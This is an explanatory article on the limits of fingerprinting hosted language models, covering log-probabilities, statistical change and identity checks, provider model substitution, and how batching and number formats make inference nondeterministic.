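# Limits of model fingerprinting when providers change hosted models

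## What is a model fingerprint, and what does it mean to enrol one?

A model fingerprint is a record of how a language model answers a chosen set of prompts. Someone makes the record at a known time, keeps it, and later sends the same prompts again to find out whether a service still runs the same model. Fingerprints are needed because most people use large language models as hosted services, where the model runs on a provider's computers and users send text and get text back. *AdaptPrint* (2026), a paper on identifying such services, separates white-box fingerprinting, which uses a model's weights or internal activations, from black-box fingerprinting, which uses only queries and responses. Users and outside auditors of a hosted model nearly always have to use black-box fingerprinting. Fingerprints differ from watermarks, which an owner embeds in a model or its output to prove ownership.

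### Logits, temperature and log-probabilities

A language model writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes one number, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A function called softmax then turns the logits into probabilities. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, give the probability of token *i* as

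$$P(i,T) = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

where *z* stands for a token's logit, the sum runs over the whole vocabulary, and *T* is the temperature, a setting that controls how random the output is. The log-probability of a token is the logarithm of its probability at temperature 1.

Suppose a prompt asks for a colour and the model has only three tokens to choose from, with logits of 2, 1 and 0.

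| Token | Logit | Probability at T = 0.5 | Probability at T = 1 | Probability at T = 2 | Log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| blue | 2 | 86.7% | 66.5% | 50.6% | −0.41 |
| red | 1 | 11.7% | 24.5% | 30.7% | −1.41 |
| green | 0 | 1.6% | 9.0% | 18.6% | −2.41 |

Sampling favours the most likely token more strongly at low temperatures and chooses more evenly among tokens at high ones. The log-probabilities in the last column don't change with temperature, and the differences between them equal the differences between the logits. Log-probabilities are therefore usually the closest an outsider can get to the numbers the model computes.

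The system can pick a token by sampling, which draws one at random according to the probabilities. It can also use greedy decoding, which users request by setting the temperature to 0. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so this model would answer "blue" every time. Suppose the provider alters the model slightly and the logit for "red" rises from 1 to 1.9. The greedy answer is still "blue", but sampling at temperature 1 now produces "red" 44% of the time instead of 24.5%. In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) object to audits based on greedy decoding because they compare only the top choices, while users often sample from the whole distribution.

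Log-probabilities would show the shift directly, since the figure for "red" moves from −1.41 to −0.81, but many services do not provide them. According to OpenAI's reference page *Create chat completion*, developers using that interface can request log-probabilities for up to 20 of the most likely tokens at each position, though support varies by model. GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, supports neither log-probabilities nor a custom temperature, according to OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026). Chauvin and colleagues tried 710 working addresses on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, and 164 (23%) returned log-probabilities. Where log-probabilities are unavailable, the verifier has to send the same prompt many times and count the answers, which gives a rougher estimate of the same distribution.

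### One name, several configurations

A user usually wants to identify a checkpoint, which is one fixed set of trained model weights, but can only reach an endpoint, an address through which a provider serves a model under some name. The serving stack sits between the checkpoint and the endpoint. It consists of the hardware, the inference software, how the provider batches and routes requests, and the system prompt, which is text that the provider or developer places before the user's own.

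A name does not determine all of this, and some names are meant to refer to different snapshots over time. OpenAI updated the snapshot behind chat-latest in June, August and October 2026, and warns that it will keep doing so. The same model can also have several names. Bruckner (2026), in *One Token Is Enough*, had to remove duplicates from a catalogue of 342 models because the same weights often appear as a rolling alias, a dated snapshot and a free tier.

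Other model names fix the weights but leave the rest of the stack free to change. Anthropic tells developers in its documentation that the weights behind a given Claude model ID stay fixed, but that changes to the request router, safety classifiers and sampling logic can occasionally cause minor differences in behaviour. Faults can cause larger differences. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes serving Claude on three kinds of hardware and explains how a routing error sent some Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for much longer inputs. The error affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first and 16% in the worst hour. Routing was also "sticky", so a user sent to a wrong server once tended to be sent there again. Two people who fingerprinted Sonnet 4 during the worst hour could have recorded different results with no way of knowing it. Ristea and Mavroudis (2026),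 in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, conclude that providers use a public model name to route requests, but the name does not identify which system a safety claim was about.

### Making a fingerprint and using it

Enrolling a model means recording its fingerprint at a known time so that later answers can be compared with it. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives a recent worked example involving relays, which are resellers that pass requests on to other companies' models and could quietly substitute a cheaper one.

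They wrote five probes, prompts that ask the model to choose from a small set such as letters, numbers or colours. They sent each probe 1,000 times to an endpoint they trusted, in most cases the model developer's own service. A fixed rule sorted every reply into a category, with a separate category for replies that broke the required format. For each probe, they stored the prompt, the requested settings, the categories, the sorting rule, the number of requests, the raw counts and the share of replies in each category. A different temperature or sorting rule would change the shares even if the model stayed the same, and the number of requests determines how precisely the shares are known.

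Later probing takes less work. The auditor sends each of the five probes to the relay 50 times, for 250 requests in total, and compares the new counts with the stored ones. For each probe, a chi-squared test measures how far the two sets of counts lie from what a single shared distribution would produce. The test gives a p-value, the probability of a gap at least that large if both sets came from the same distribution. A formula then combines the five p-values into one, giving most weight to the probes that show the clearest difference, and the auditor flags the relay if the combined value is 0.05 or lower. For the four models that Miao and colleagues priced, enrolment cost between 6 and 96 US cents and each later audit between 0.3 and 4.8 cents. Every later audit reuses the stored record, so the method stays cheap only while that record remains valid.

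Bruckner's protocol is a clearer example of how distance and threshold are used. It has ten one-word tasks, such as naming a random animal, in four languages. For each of the 40 combinations, it computes the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the distributions of enrolled and new answers, which is 0 when they are identical and 1 when they have no answer in common. The verifier averages the results and accepts that the endpoint serves the enrolled model if the average does not exceed a threshold, τ.

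To choose τ, the verifier must know how far apart two recordings of the same unchanged model tend to be, which the fingerprint alone doesn't show. Without this, the verifier can't interpret an average distance of, say, 0.2. On single task-and-language combinations, Bruckner measured a median distance of 0.075 between two halves of one model's answers and 0.489 between the answers of different models. A baseline consists of the enrolled fingerprint, this knowledge of normal variation, and the threshold that follows from it.

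### False alarms and missed changes

A check can raise a false alarm by flagging an endpoint that still serves the enrolled model as before, or miss a change by passing an endpoint that does not. Raising the threshold τ makes false alarms rarer and missed changes more common. Researchers often summarise a method by its equal error rate, which is the rate of both errors at the threshold where they match.

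Bruckner reports an equal error rate of 7.3% with all 40 combinations, 10.6% with eight, and 23.3% with only one. With all 40, the test would wrongly flag about seven in every hundred honest endpoints and pass about seven in every hundred impostors.

The share of alarms that are real depends on how common substitution is. If ten of 1,000 endpoints serve the wrong model, the check would catch about nine of them and wrongly flag about 72 others, so roughly one alarm in nine would be real. That share rises a great deal if substitution is widespread. Gao and colleagues found that 11 of the 31 commercial endpoints they tested in the summer of 2024 differed from the weights Meta had published for its Llama models.

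An equal error rate also depends on the comparisons behind it. Bruckner's honest cases were two interleaved halves of a single collection, recorded over the same period. The 7.3% therefore leaves out almost everything that might happen to a service between enrolment and a check some months later, and Bruckner notes that fingerprints drift as models are updated and that verifiers must refresh them. The impostors were different models, which are easier to catch than a lightly altered version of the same model. When Gao and colleagues tested for quantisation (storing weights at lower numerical precision to save money) and for watermarking, their best test had a median power (the share of real differences detected) of 77.4% with about ten samples per prompt.

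Methods that use p-values set the false-alarm rate in advance. Miao and colleagues use a cut-off of 0.05, which gives about one false alarm in every twenty audits of an honest endpoint. That may be acceptable for an occasional audit, but a monitor that ran the same test every hour would raise more than one false alarm a day on average, even if the service never changed.

### Is this model X, or is this the same as last month?

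Verifiers use fingerprints for identity checks and change checks. An identity check tests whether an endpoint serves a particular model. For this, the verifier needs a reference deployment, which is a copy of the model that it trusts and enrols from. A change check tests whether an endpoint behaves as it did before, and requires only that endpoint's earlier answers. Gao and colleagues treat both as a two-sample test of whether two sets of outputs come from the same distribution. The tests differ only in the source of the reference sample, which is the published weights for an identity check and the same service at an earlier date for a change check.

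*Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes Stability Monitor, a system that checks whether an endpoint has changed. It records a baseline from 800 short requests, takes a new fingerprint every few hours, and adds up the evidence of a difference across all comparisons since the baseline. Once the evidence passes a preset level, the system declares a change event and adopts the latest fingerprint as the new baseline. It doesn't need a trusted copy of the model, but without one, an endpoint that consistently served the wrong model from the first day would pass every check.

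A provider can also change its serving software while keeping the same weights. In February 2026 OpenAI reworked its inference software so that GPT-5.2 ran about 40% faster, and stated that the weights were unchanged. An identity check should pass such an endpoint, but a change check would be right to flag it if the new software shifted the distribution of answers at all. Chauvin and colleagues point out that some identity methods deliberately ignore small differences so that they can still recognise a model after minor alterations. Ristea and Mavroudis add that a method tuned to tell one company's model from another's will not necessarily detect when a single endpoint moves to a new configuration. An alarm from either kind of check does not identify the cause. Miao and colleagues state that their test alone cannot distinguish a swapped model from a hidden prompt, an added search tool or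 some other change in the serving stack.

A verifier can download an open-weight model and run the reference deployment on its own hardware. The weights of closed models are secret, so the usual reference is the developer's own service. That works for auditing a reseller, but a customer who buys directly from the developer has no independent copy to compare against and can only run the change check.

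### Who relies on the answer

Software developers mostly want to know whether a model's behaviour has changed. A program that reads a model's output may depend on a certain layout, and Leshin and colleagues describe how a drift in formatting or tone can break it while the service is up, fast and apparently healthy. Its developer may care little which checkpoint is behind the endpoint, as long as the model behaves as it did when the tests passed.

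Researchers who repeat an experiment need to know whether they reached the same system. If a second group queries the same endpoint and gets a different result, the original finding may have been wrong, the methods may have differed, or the model may have changed. Ristea and Mavroudis give the example of April 2025, when an OpenAI update made GPT-4o markedly more flattering and the company reversed it within four days. The model's name stayed the same, and researchers who had evaluated it a few days earlier could not tell whether their findings still held.

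Auditors and regulators face the most demanding version of the problem because they want a finding made on one date to stay valid afterwards. An auditor often tests a model through a private endpoint before its release. On release day, the auditor needs an identity check against that endpoint to establish that the public is getting the model that passed. After that, the auditor needs change checks for as long as the finding is supposed to apply.

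## Why do repeatable log-probabilities make verification easy and brittle?

Checks on sampled text need a threshold because the answers vary even when nothing has changed. Log-probabilities avoid this variation because the model computes them before the system picks a token. If the weights, input and arithmetic all stay the same, so do the log-probabilities. In that ideal case, a verifier can record the log-probabilities for one prompt, send the prompt again later, and check for an exact match. This takes one query to record the original values and one per check, and any mismatch proves that something has changed.

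The condition about arithmetic is the hard one to meet. Computers round as they calculate, so the same sum can come out slightly differently if the software adds the terms in another order or stores them in another number format. A verifier who owns the hardware can control this. *API-TAIL* (2026), an auditing method from TokenRhythm Technologies, runs an open-weight model locally and computes how likely that model would have been to write each token of an endpoint's answer. It processes one response at a time and uses GPU routines that always calculate in the same way, so repeated audits of the same responses agree down to the last bit. A hosted service usually doesn't meet the condition, because it handles many customers' requests together on many machines.

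### Why a change shows on an unrelated prompt

An exact-match check would be much less useful if the verifier had to guess which prompts a change would affect. For most changes there is no need to guess. Each logit comes out of a calculation that runs through every layer of the model, and ordinary fine-tuning (further training on new examples) adjusts weights in all of those layers. The log-probabilities are also tied to one another, because each is the token's logit minus a term that all tokens share:

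$$\log p_i = z_i - \log \sum_j e^{z_j}$$

If one token's logit rises, every other token's log-probability falls, so a verifier who sees only the top 20 tokens still learns something about the rest.

Chauvin and colleagues tested how much the choice of prompt matters. They made 58 altered versions of each of five open-weight models by fine-tuning them, deleting weights or adding noise. They then tried to detect the alterations from the first output token after each of 16 prompts, which had not been matched to the alterations. They scored each prompt on a scale where 50% is guessing and 100% is perfect separation. The average was about 91%, and the longest prompt, at 33 tokens, beat the single letter "x" by only about one percentage point.

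Some changes are harder to detect. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, is a form of fine-tuning that uses less compute because it keeps the original weights fixed and trains small matrices added to them. When Chauvin and colleagues applied it to a small Qwen model, one LoRA step moved the weights about 3,000 times less than one step of full fine-tuning, and 256 LoRA steps moved them about as far as a single full step. An update that small can be lost when the software rounds numbers. In a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its components, a change to one component has no effect on a prompt that never passes through it. A provider could also shorten replies at busy times by making the model more likely to stop, which might leave the first token unchanged. A match is therefore weaker evidence than a mismatch. It shows that the model gives the same log-probabilities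 on this prompt, which makes it likely, though not certain, that the weights are the same.

### A change of 0.01 in one logit

Suppose two tokens have equal logits and no other token has any real chance. Each has a probability of 0.5 and a log-probability of −0.6931. The provider then alters the model slightly and the first token's logit rises by 0.01. Its new probability is

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-0.01}} \approx 0.5025$$

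and its log-probability rises by about 0.005, to −0.6882. If the readings are repeatable, a single new one is enough to reveal the change.

A verifier who sees only text has to estimate the two probabilities by counting answers. The usual formula for the number of answers needed from each version of the model is

$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\left[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\right]}{(p_2-p_1)^2}$$

where 1.96 corresponds to a 5% false-alarm rate and 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting the change. With probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5025, the numerator is about 3.92 and the denominator 0.00000625, so the verifier needs roughly 630,000 answers before the change and as many after it.

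| Rise in one logit | New probability | Rise in log-probability | Sampled answers needed per side |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7311 | 0.380 | about 66 |
| 0.1 | 0.5250 | 0.049 | about 6,300 |
| 0.01 | 0.5025 | 0.005 | about 630,000 |
| 0.001 | 0.50025 | 0.0005 | about 63 million |

The number of answers needed to detect a change is inversely proportional to the square of the difference in probability, so a change one tenth the size takes a hundred times as many answers. With repeatable log-probabilities, one reading is enough whatever the size of the change, as long as the service reports enough decimal places.

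The number format can also hide small changes in a model's logits. In *Extracting Model Precision from 20 Logprobs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues worked out which format several commercial models use. Converting logits to log-probabilities shifts them all by the same amount, so the researchers searched for a shift that would turn the 20 reported values back into numbers that a given format can represent. They found that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 use BF16, a 16-bit format. Neighbouring BF16 values between 16 and 32 are 0.125 apart, so a logit of 20 that rose by 0.01 would be rounded back to 20.

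If a logit is equally likely to fall anywhere between two representable values 0.125 apart, raising it by 0.01 has about an 8% chance of pushing it across a rounding boundary, which would change the stored value by 0.125. If 20 such logits each moved by 0.01 and their positions were unrelated, the chance that at least one stored value would change is about 81%. A verifier should therefore compare every log-probability the endpoint returns, preferably on more than one prompt.

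### Why the same check breaks so easily

An exact-match check can only pass or fail. A stored log-probability of −0.6931 fails to match both −0.6932 and −5, so a rounding difference gives the same result as a different model. The check also can't distinguish harmful changes from harmless ones. Chauvin and colleagues found a change that looked harmless while monitoring a free endpoint run by the provider Chutes. The returned tokens changed but their probabilities stayed the same, probably because of a superficial change to the tokeniser, the component that converts between text and tokens. Any exact-match check that stored the tokens alongside their log-probabilities would have failed from then on.

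A verifier can't judge the size of a mismatch from a baseline that holds a single value for each token, because the baseline doesn't show how much that value normally varies. Suppose the stored log-probability is −0.6931 and the new reading is −0.6882, as in the example above. That difference proves a change if the endpoint is perfectly repeatable, but it is no evidence of one if readings usually vary by 0.02 in either direction. Allowing a tolerance of 0.02 would stop the false alarms but also hide the 0.01 change, and the verifier would need repeated readings to arrive at that tolerance.

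Log-probabilities from real endpoints vary between identical requests. Chauvin and colleagues sent the letter "x" to GPT-4.1 over two weeks in August 2025 and found that each token's log-probability fluctuated around an average. The other requests processed alongside a query can be enough to cause this, even when the weights haven't changed. Once such variation appears, an exact baseline no longer works, even if it was recorded perfectly.

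Requiring more probes to match exactly causes more false alarms, even though adding probes normally makes a check more reliable. Suppose an unchanged endpoint returns exactly the stored log-probabilities nine times out of ten. A check with one probe raises a false alarm 10% of the time. If all ten probes in a check must match, the false-alarm rate rises to 65%, assuming mismatches are independent.

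*DiFR* (2025) describes a way to verify a provider's outputs in which the provider and the verifier share a random seed, the starting value for the random draws, so sampling no longer causes differences between them. More than 98% of their tokens then match exactly. But if 2% of tokens differed independently, only about 13% of 100-token answers would match in full. Log-probabilities are harder to match exactly than tokens, because small numerical differences change them but usually leave the chosen token the same.

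*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) examines whether customers can catch a provider that secretly swaps an advertised model for a cheaper one. Log-probabilities are attractive for this because ordinary queries and responses reveal so little about the model. However, the paper's September 2025 version concludes that log-probability methods are "defeated by inherent inference nondeterminism" in production. This is right about exact matching but too strong for log-probabilities in general, since Chauvin and colleagues detected very small changes by comparing averages of repeated readings.

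### Who can still get log-probabilities

To check a model's identity exactly, a verifier needs a trusted copy of the weights and must reproduce the provider's arithmetic, but providers seldom publish their full hardware and software set-up. A hidden system prompt would also change the log-probabilities, because it is part of the input. Checking only whether the model has changed does not require a copy of the weights, but both checks require the provider to return log-probabilities.

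In a 2025 survey by Chauvin and colleagues, 23% of OpenRouter endpoints returned log-probabilities. Of these, endpoints run by Fireworks and Azure returned five per token, those run by xAI returned eight, and the rest returned 20. They served every xAI model then available, several OpenAI models, and open-weight models from the Qwen, Gemma, Llama, DeepSeek and Mistral families. Access to log-probabilities from the newest closed models has since narrowed considerably.

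At OpenAI, access to log-probabilities now depends on reasoning effort, which sets how much a model reasons before it answers. *Using GPT-6*, OpenAI's developer guide, says to remove the log-probability settings from any request whose reasoning effort is not "none". GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol have no "none" option, so verifiers can't get log-probabilities from either. A verifier could enrol GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna with reasoning switched off. But Terra's default effort is "medium", and a fingerprint taken without reasoning would miss a change that affected only how the service runs the model with reasoning on. The restriction predates GPT-6. *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, quotes a GPT-5 series error message saying that reasoning models do not support log-probabilities.

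xAI has gone from full support to none on its newer models. Its API reference lists log-probabilities as unsupported for Grok 4.20 and later, and adds that the service silently ignores the setting. A monitoring script that asks for them will get a normal answer with the numbers missing, and no error to alert its owner.

Google's support for log-probabilities has been the least steady. In July 2025, Dong (2025) announced in *Unlock Gemini's reasoning* that they were officially available for Gemini on Vertex AI, Google's cloud platform. By late October, users in the forum thread *Logprobs is not enabled for Gemini models* reported that log-probability requests to Gemini 2.5 had stopped working and that they could find no announcement of the change. The Gemini 3 and 3.1 previews returned log-probabilities for a time, but users in *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?* reported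 that the same requests began to be rejected overnight. One added that Gemini 2.5 had just stopped returning them too.

By August 2026, a user named J_Kvt had found that log-probabilities worked on Gemini 2.5 Flash but not on the newer models, as described in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*. The reply on Google's forum was that this was intended and that the 3.X models no longer return log-probabilities. A verifier who had recorded Gemini 3's log-probabilities as a baseline would no longer have been able to check the model against it, whether or not the model had changed.

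Providers have reasons to withhold log-probabilities. Chauvin and colleagues note that researchers have used them to reconstruct hidden prompts and extract parts of a model's design, including its final layer. Smaller restrictions can also interfere with verification. On 24 September 2025, within a single hour, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 output tokens from GPT-4.1 models reached through OpenRouter, which blocked the one-token requests that Chauvin and colleagues had been sending. OpenAI's own interface still accepted one-token requests.

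Exact log-probability checks are therefore most practical for open-weight models, where anyone can compute the reference values and some hosts return log-probabilities to compare with them. If the host returns only text, the verifier can still use the weights to score that text, as *API-TAIL* does. It measures how surprising each response is under the claimed model, adjusts for the endpoint's apparent temperature, and counts the responses that are still unusually surprising. It sets the threshold from local runs under 16 to 19 legitimate configurations, because honest providers choose different temperatures, repetition penalties and system prompts.

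In tests on endpoints that secretly answered 10% of requests with another model, the method detected the substitution at least 69% of the time with 200 requests in 13 of 16 settings. Each audit cost less than 16 US cents in API charges. But the method caught no substitutions, even with 400 requests, when the claimed model was Qwen3.8-27B, the substitute was its predecessor as served by the developer, and the requests used the provider's default settings. If log-probabilities were repeatable, a verifier would need to receive only one substituted answer, and at the same 10% rate, 29 requests would give a 95% chance of that.

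## Why does an unchanged model return different numbers?

A hosted model's answers vary for two unrelated reasons. At temperatures above 0, the system deliberately picks tokens at random, which Chauvin and colleagues call intentional non-determinism. The arithmetic behind the probabilities also varies slightly between requests, even with the same weights and prompt, which they call unintentional non-determinism. Greedy decoding removes the random picks, and log-probabilities never contain them, but the differences in arithmetic remain and are enough to make an exact-match check fail.

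### Rounding depends on the order of addition

Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, show how the order of addition can change a rounded total. They add 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1 in BF16, a 16-bit format commonly used to run language models. BF16 has no values between 1 and 1.0078. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.0043, and adding 1 gives 1.0043, which rounds up to 1.0078. Adding 0.0016 to 1 first gives 1.0016, which rounds down to 1, and adding 0.0027 to that gives 1.0027, which also rounds down to 1. In FP32, a 32-bit format with much finer steps, both orders give the same result.

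Each entry in a language model's matrix products is a sum of thousands of terms, and rounding can make the total depend on the order in which they are added. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, which Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab published in September 2025, demonstrates this with eight numbers that should add up to zero. They shuffled the numbers 10,000 times and got 102 different totals.

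On a GPU, the order of addition depends on the kernel, a small program that carries out one operation such as a matrix multiplication. Many engineers attribute the variation to GPU cores finishing their shares of a sum in an unpredictable order, and Yuan and colleagues give a similar explanation. Thinking Machines Lab disputes this. Its researchers multiplied the same two matrices 1,000 times on a GPU and got identical bits every time. They point out that the kernels a model uses to produce text almost never add numbers in the order the cores finish. If the server received exactly the same set of requests twice, it would return identical results.

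### Other users' requests change the order

A server processes requests from many users together in a batch, and its kernels divide up the work according to the size of the batch. In practice the server never receives the same set of requests twice, so the kernels may divide up the work for an identical request differently each time.

Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CoRun*, illustrate this with a kernel that adds up rows of four numbers on two GPU cores. If the batch has only one row, the kernel splits it so that both cores have something to do. One core adds the first two numbers, the other adds the last two, and the kernel combines the subtotals. If the batch has four rows, there is enough work to give each core whole rows, and each core adds its rows from left to right. With a row of 1, 0.003, 0.003 and 0.003 in BF16, the two methods give different totals:

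| Rows in the batch | Order of addition | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1 + 0.003) + (0.003 + 0.003) | 1.0078 |
| 4 | ((1 + 0.003) + 0.003) + 0.003 | 1 |

The true total is 1.009. Real kernels often make the discrepancies smaller by keeping running totals in a higher-precision format, but the remaining discrepancies then pass through dozens of layers before they reach the logits.

Batch size depends on how busy the server is. A user who sends the same prompt at quiet and busy times can therefore get different logits, and cannot see the other requests that caused the difference. According to Thinking Machines Lab, this is the main reason nearly all hosted models give varying results, and it applies to CPUs and Google's TPUs as well as GPUs.

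Servers also vary how they process a single request. They may split a long prompt into chunks, or reuse stored work from an earlier request that began with the same text. They also process a prompt's tokens together but generate the answer one token at a time. *Vosti* (Qin, Du and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of each difference on Llama 3.1 8B, using one GPU and the open-source inference engine vLLM, and compared complete sets of logits bit by bit. The logits matched in 177 of 296 comparisons when only the batch changed, and in 49 of 90 when the chunk size changed.

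Reusing stored work left only 3 of 14 comparisons matching, which matters for anyone who sends the same probe repeatedly. In Bruckner's survey, 13.4% of requests were reported as reusing part of an earlier prompt. Bruckner argues that this reuse changes a request's cost and speed but not the distribution of answers. That assumption is reasonable for counting sampled words, but the *Vosti* results show that it doesn't hold for exact log-probabilities.

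Agreement was worst between generating a text and reading it. Qin and colleagues had the model generate an answer token by token, then fed the finished answer back in as a prompt and compared the logits at each position. They matched at only 53 of 384 positions. An auditor who scores a provider's text on a local copy of the model, as *API-TAIL* does, makes the same comparison, and so should not expect exact agreement even with the same weights, engine and GPU as the provider.

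### How a rounding difference reaches the text

Small differences in logits usually leave the text unchanged, because greedy decoding picks a different token only if the top two are nearly tied. In an example from Yuan and colleagues, one run assigned "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In another run the figures were 46.64% and 46.65%, so the model wrote "have" instead.

The first pair of figures implies a gap of 0.125 between the two logits, which is exactly one BF16 step for logits between 16 and 32. One rounding step therefore seems to have been enough to change the word. It also moved the log-probability of "know" by about 0.065. In the earlier example, the slight change to the model raised a logit by 0.01 and moved a log-probability by only 0.005.

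Thinking Machines Lab tested how often such ties occur in a long answer by sending the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model, at temperature 0. Each answer ran to 1,000 tokens. The researchers got 80 distinct answers, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All the answers agreed for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and the other eight as "New York City". A verifier who had stored any one of these answers in full could expect a new one to match it at most 8% of the time, while a check of the first 100 tokens would have passed every time.

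In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern when they ran 350 requests through Llama 3.1 8B one at a time and then again in ordinary batches. The two answers to a request typically matched for hundreds of tokens, and some matched for all 512. After the first difference, most pairs diverged almost completely, because each token depends on the ones before it.

These differences have less room to build up in one-word answers. Bruckner asked each model each one-word question three times at temperature 0. The answers agreed for 90.4% of the task-and-language combinations within a single provider, and for 84.5% when Bruckner pooled different providers of the same model. Each deployment tended to give a stable answer, but the answers sometimes differed between deployments. Three repeats are too few to show that an answer is fully stable, though, because if a prompt's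 answer changed one time in ten, all three would still agree 73% of the time.

Many services give different results at temperature 0 than at very low temperatures. The results should be almost the same, because sampling approaches greedy decoding as the temperature falls. Chauvin tested this in *Cheaply detecting changes in LLM APIs* by sending 1,000 short inputs three times each to 93 endpoints from 38 providers. He measured how many requests it took to find an input whose first output token varied. That number approached a limit as the temperature fell, but for many providers it differed from that limit at exactly 0.

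Chauvin has no explanation for the jump. Exact ties could explain part of it. Sampling at a tiny temperature breaks a tie at random, while greedy decoding may always pick the tied token that comes first in the vocabulary. Until someone finds the cause, verifiers should not compare a baseline recorded at temperature 0 with answers sampled at 0.0001.

### Different machines and number formats

Batch size rises and falls with traffic, but a change of hardware or software can shift the results for as long as it lasts. Yuan and colleagues ran four models with greedy decoding on 12 set-ups, combining two GPU types, two GPU counts and three batch sizes. Across the set-ups, one reasoning model's accuracy on a mathematics competition had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points in BF16, 5.74 points in FP16 (a 16-bit format with finer steps than BF16) and zero in FP32. The length of its answers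 had a standard deviation of about 9,200 tokens in BF16, because a reasoning model's long output gives an early difference more time to grow.

The number format can change the text even on the same GPU. Du, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, compared BF16 with FP16 on six models and found that between 49% and 100% of greedy answers differed. Repeated runs in either format gave identical bits, so a verifier who tested only one format would have thought the model perfectly repeatable. A small Llama-type model gave different answers in the two formats to 59 of 100 mathematics questions. For 30 of those 59, the top two tokens were exactly tied in BF16 at the point where the answers diverged. Du and colleagues note that a provider may run one copy of a model in BF16 and another in FP16 just because of a software default.

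Mixture-of-experts models can turn a rounding difference into a much larger one, because they choose the experts for each token by score. If two experts are nearly tied, a tiny difference can send the token through different weights. Some systems also limit how many tokens an expert can process at once, so other users' tokens can reach that limit and force a token elsewhere.

A single endpoint may combine several of these set-ups. Chauvin and colleagues point out that providers are likely to send successive requests to different GPUs. If the machines differ, the endpoint's readings can switch between several typical values instead of scattering around one.

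Cai and colleagues tested whether a verifier who has the weights can reproduce a hosted model's answers. They sent 100 ordinary chat prompts to various hosted copies of Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B, asked for greedy decoding, and compared the answers with those from their own copies. None of the answers matched exactly. Batching alone probably doesn't explain this, since more than half of the requests that Gond and colleagues ran in batches were repeatable without correction. Lasting differences between the providers' set-ups and the local one are a likelier cause. When Cai and colleagues changed only the engine or the type of GPU on their own machines, the log-probabilities of the first 20 tokens differed.

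### Making the order the same every time

Thinking Machines Lab fixed the batching problem with batch-invariant kernels, which add numbers in the same order whatever the size of the batch. It had to rewrite the three operations in a standard model that involve long sums: normalisation, matrix multiplication and attention (the step in which the model combines information from earlier tokens). In attention, an ordinary kernel might divide 1,000 earlier tokens into four groups of 250 when it needs four cores, and into a different number of groups when the load changes. The new kernel always divides them into three groups of 256 and one of 232, so the order of addition no longer depends on the load. With these kernels, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical.

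The fix slows generation because a kernel with a fixed order can't adapt to make the best use of the GPU. On a smaller model, the time to generate 1,000 short answers rose from 26 seconds to 55, then fell to 42 after the researchers improved the attention kernel. SGLang, another open-source engine, added a deterministic mode the same month. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) puts the mode's average slowdown at about 34% and recommends the mode mainly for debugging and reproducibility. The mode also accepts a seed with each request, which makes sampling above temperature 0 repeatable.

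On a shared server, one customer's request for repeatable output can slow down everyone else. Gond and colleagues measured 931 tokens per second with 11 ordinary requests in a batch. When one of the 11 required deterministic output, the whole batch had to use slower kernels and the speed fell to 415 tokens per second. Their alternative method generates text with the fast kernels, rechecks it in fixed-size blocks, and redoes any part that fails. Zhao and colleagues also use the fast kernels, but they process each prompt alone and then pad every generation batch to the same size. In one of their tests, a generation step took 19.4 milliseconds with standard kernels, 88.4 with batch-invariant ones and 32.6 with padding.

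Another option is to calculate in FP32, which shrinks rounding differences from every source, including a change of GPU, but does not guarantee identical bits. Du and colleagues found that it made responses 38% slower on one type of GPU.

Support for deterministic serving has widened since 2025. Earlier vLLM documentation limited batch-invariant mode to Nvidia's H- and B-series GPUs. The current page, *Batch Invariance*, adds older Nvidia chips as well as AMD and Intel ones, and lists mixture-of-experts models such as DeepSeek-V3 among those tested. As of November 2026, the mode is still in beta and operators have to switch it on.

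Much of the interest in deterministic inference comes from reinforcement learning, where developers want the numbers from text generation to match those from training exactly. vLLM's *No More Train-Inference Mismatch* reports that one training run with matching numbers took 2.4 times as long as usual. DeepSeek's technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), describes batch-invariant kernels for both training and inference, intended for debugging and consistent training, with minimal loss of speed. There is little sign that commercial services offer repeatable output to customers. In January 2026, Gond and colleagues described deterministic inference as largely confined to debugging and verification.

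Even an engine in deterministic mode may not be fully repeatable. Qin and colleagues repeated their tests with the deterministic modes of vLLM and SGLang, using the same attention kernel in both engines:

| Engine | Model | Different batches | Different chunks | Generating vs reading | Reused prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| vLLM | Llama 3.1 8B | 296 of 296 | 90 of 90 | 384 of 384 | 14 of 14 |
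| SGLang | Llama 3.1 8B | 296 of 296 | 90 of 90 | 384 of 384 | 14 of 14 |
| vLLM | Gemma 3 4B | 193 of 296 | 0 of 90 | 5 of 384 | 11 of 14 |
| SGLang | Gemma 3 4B | 206 of 296 | 70 of 90 | 5 of 384 | 10 of 14 |

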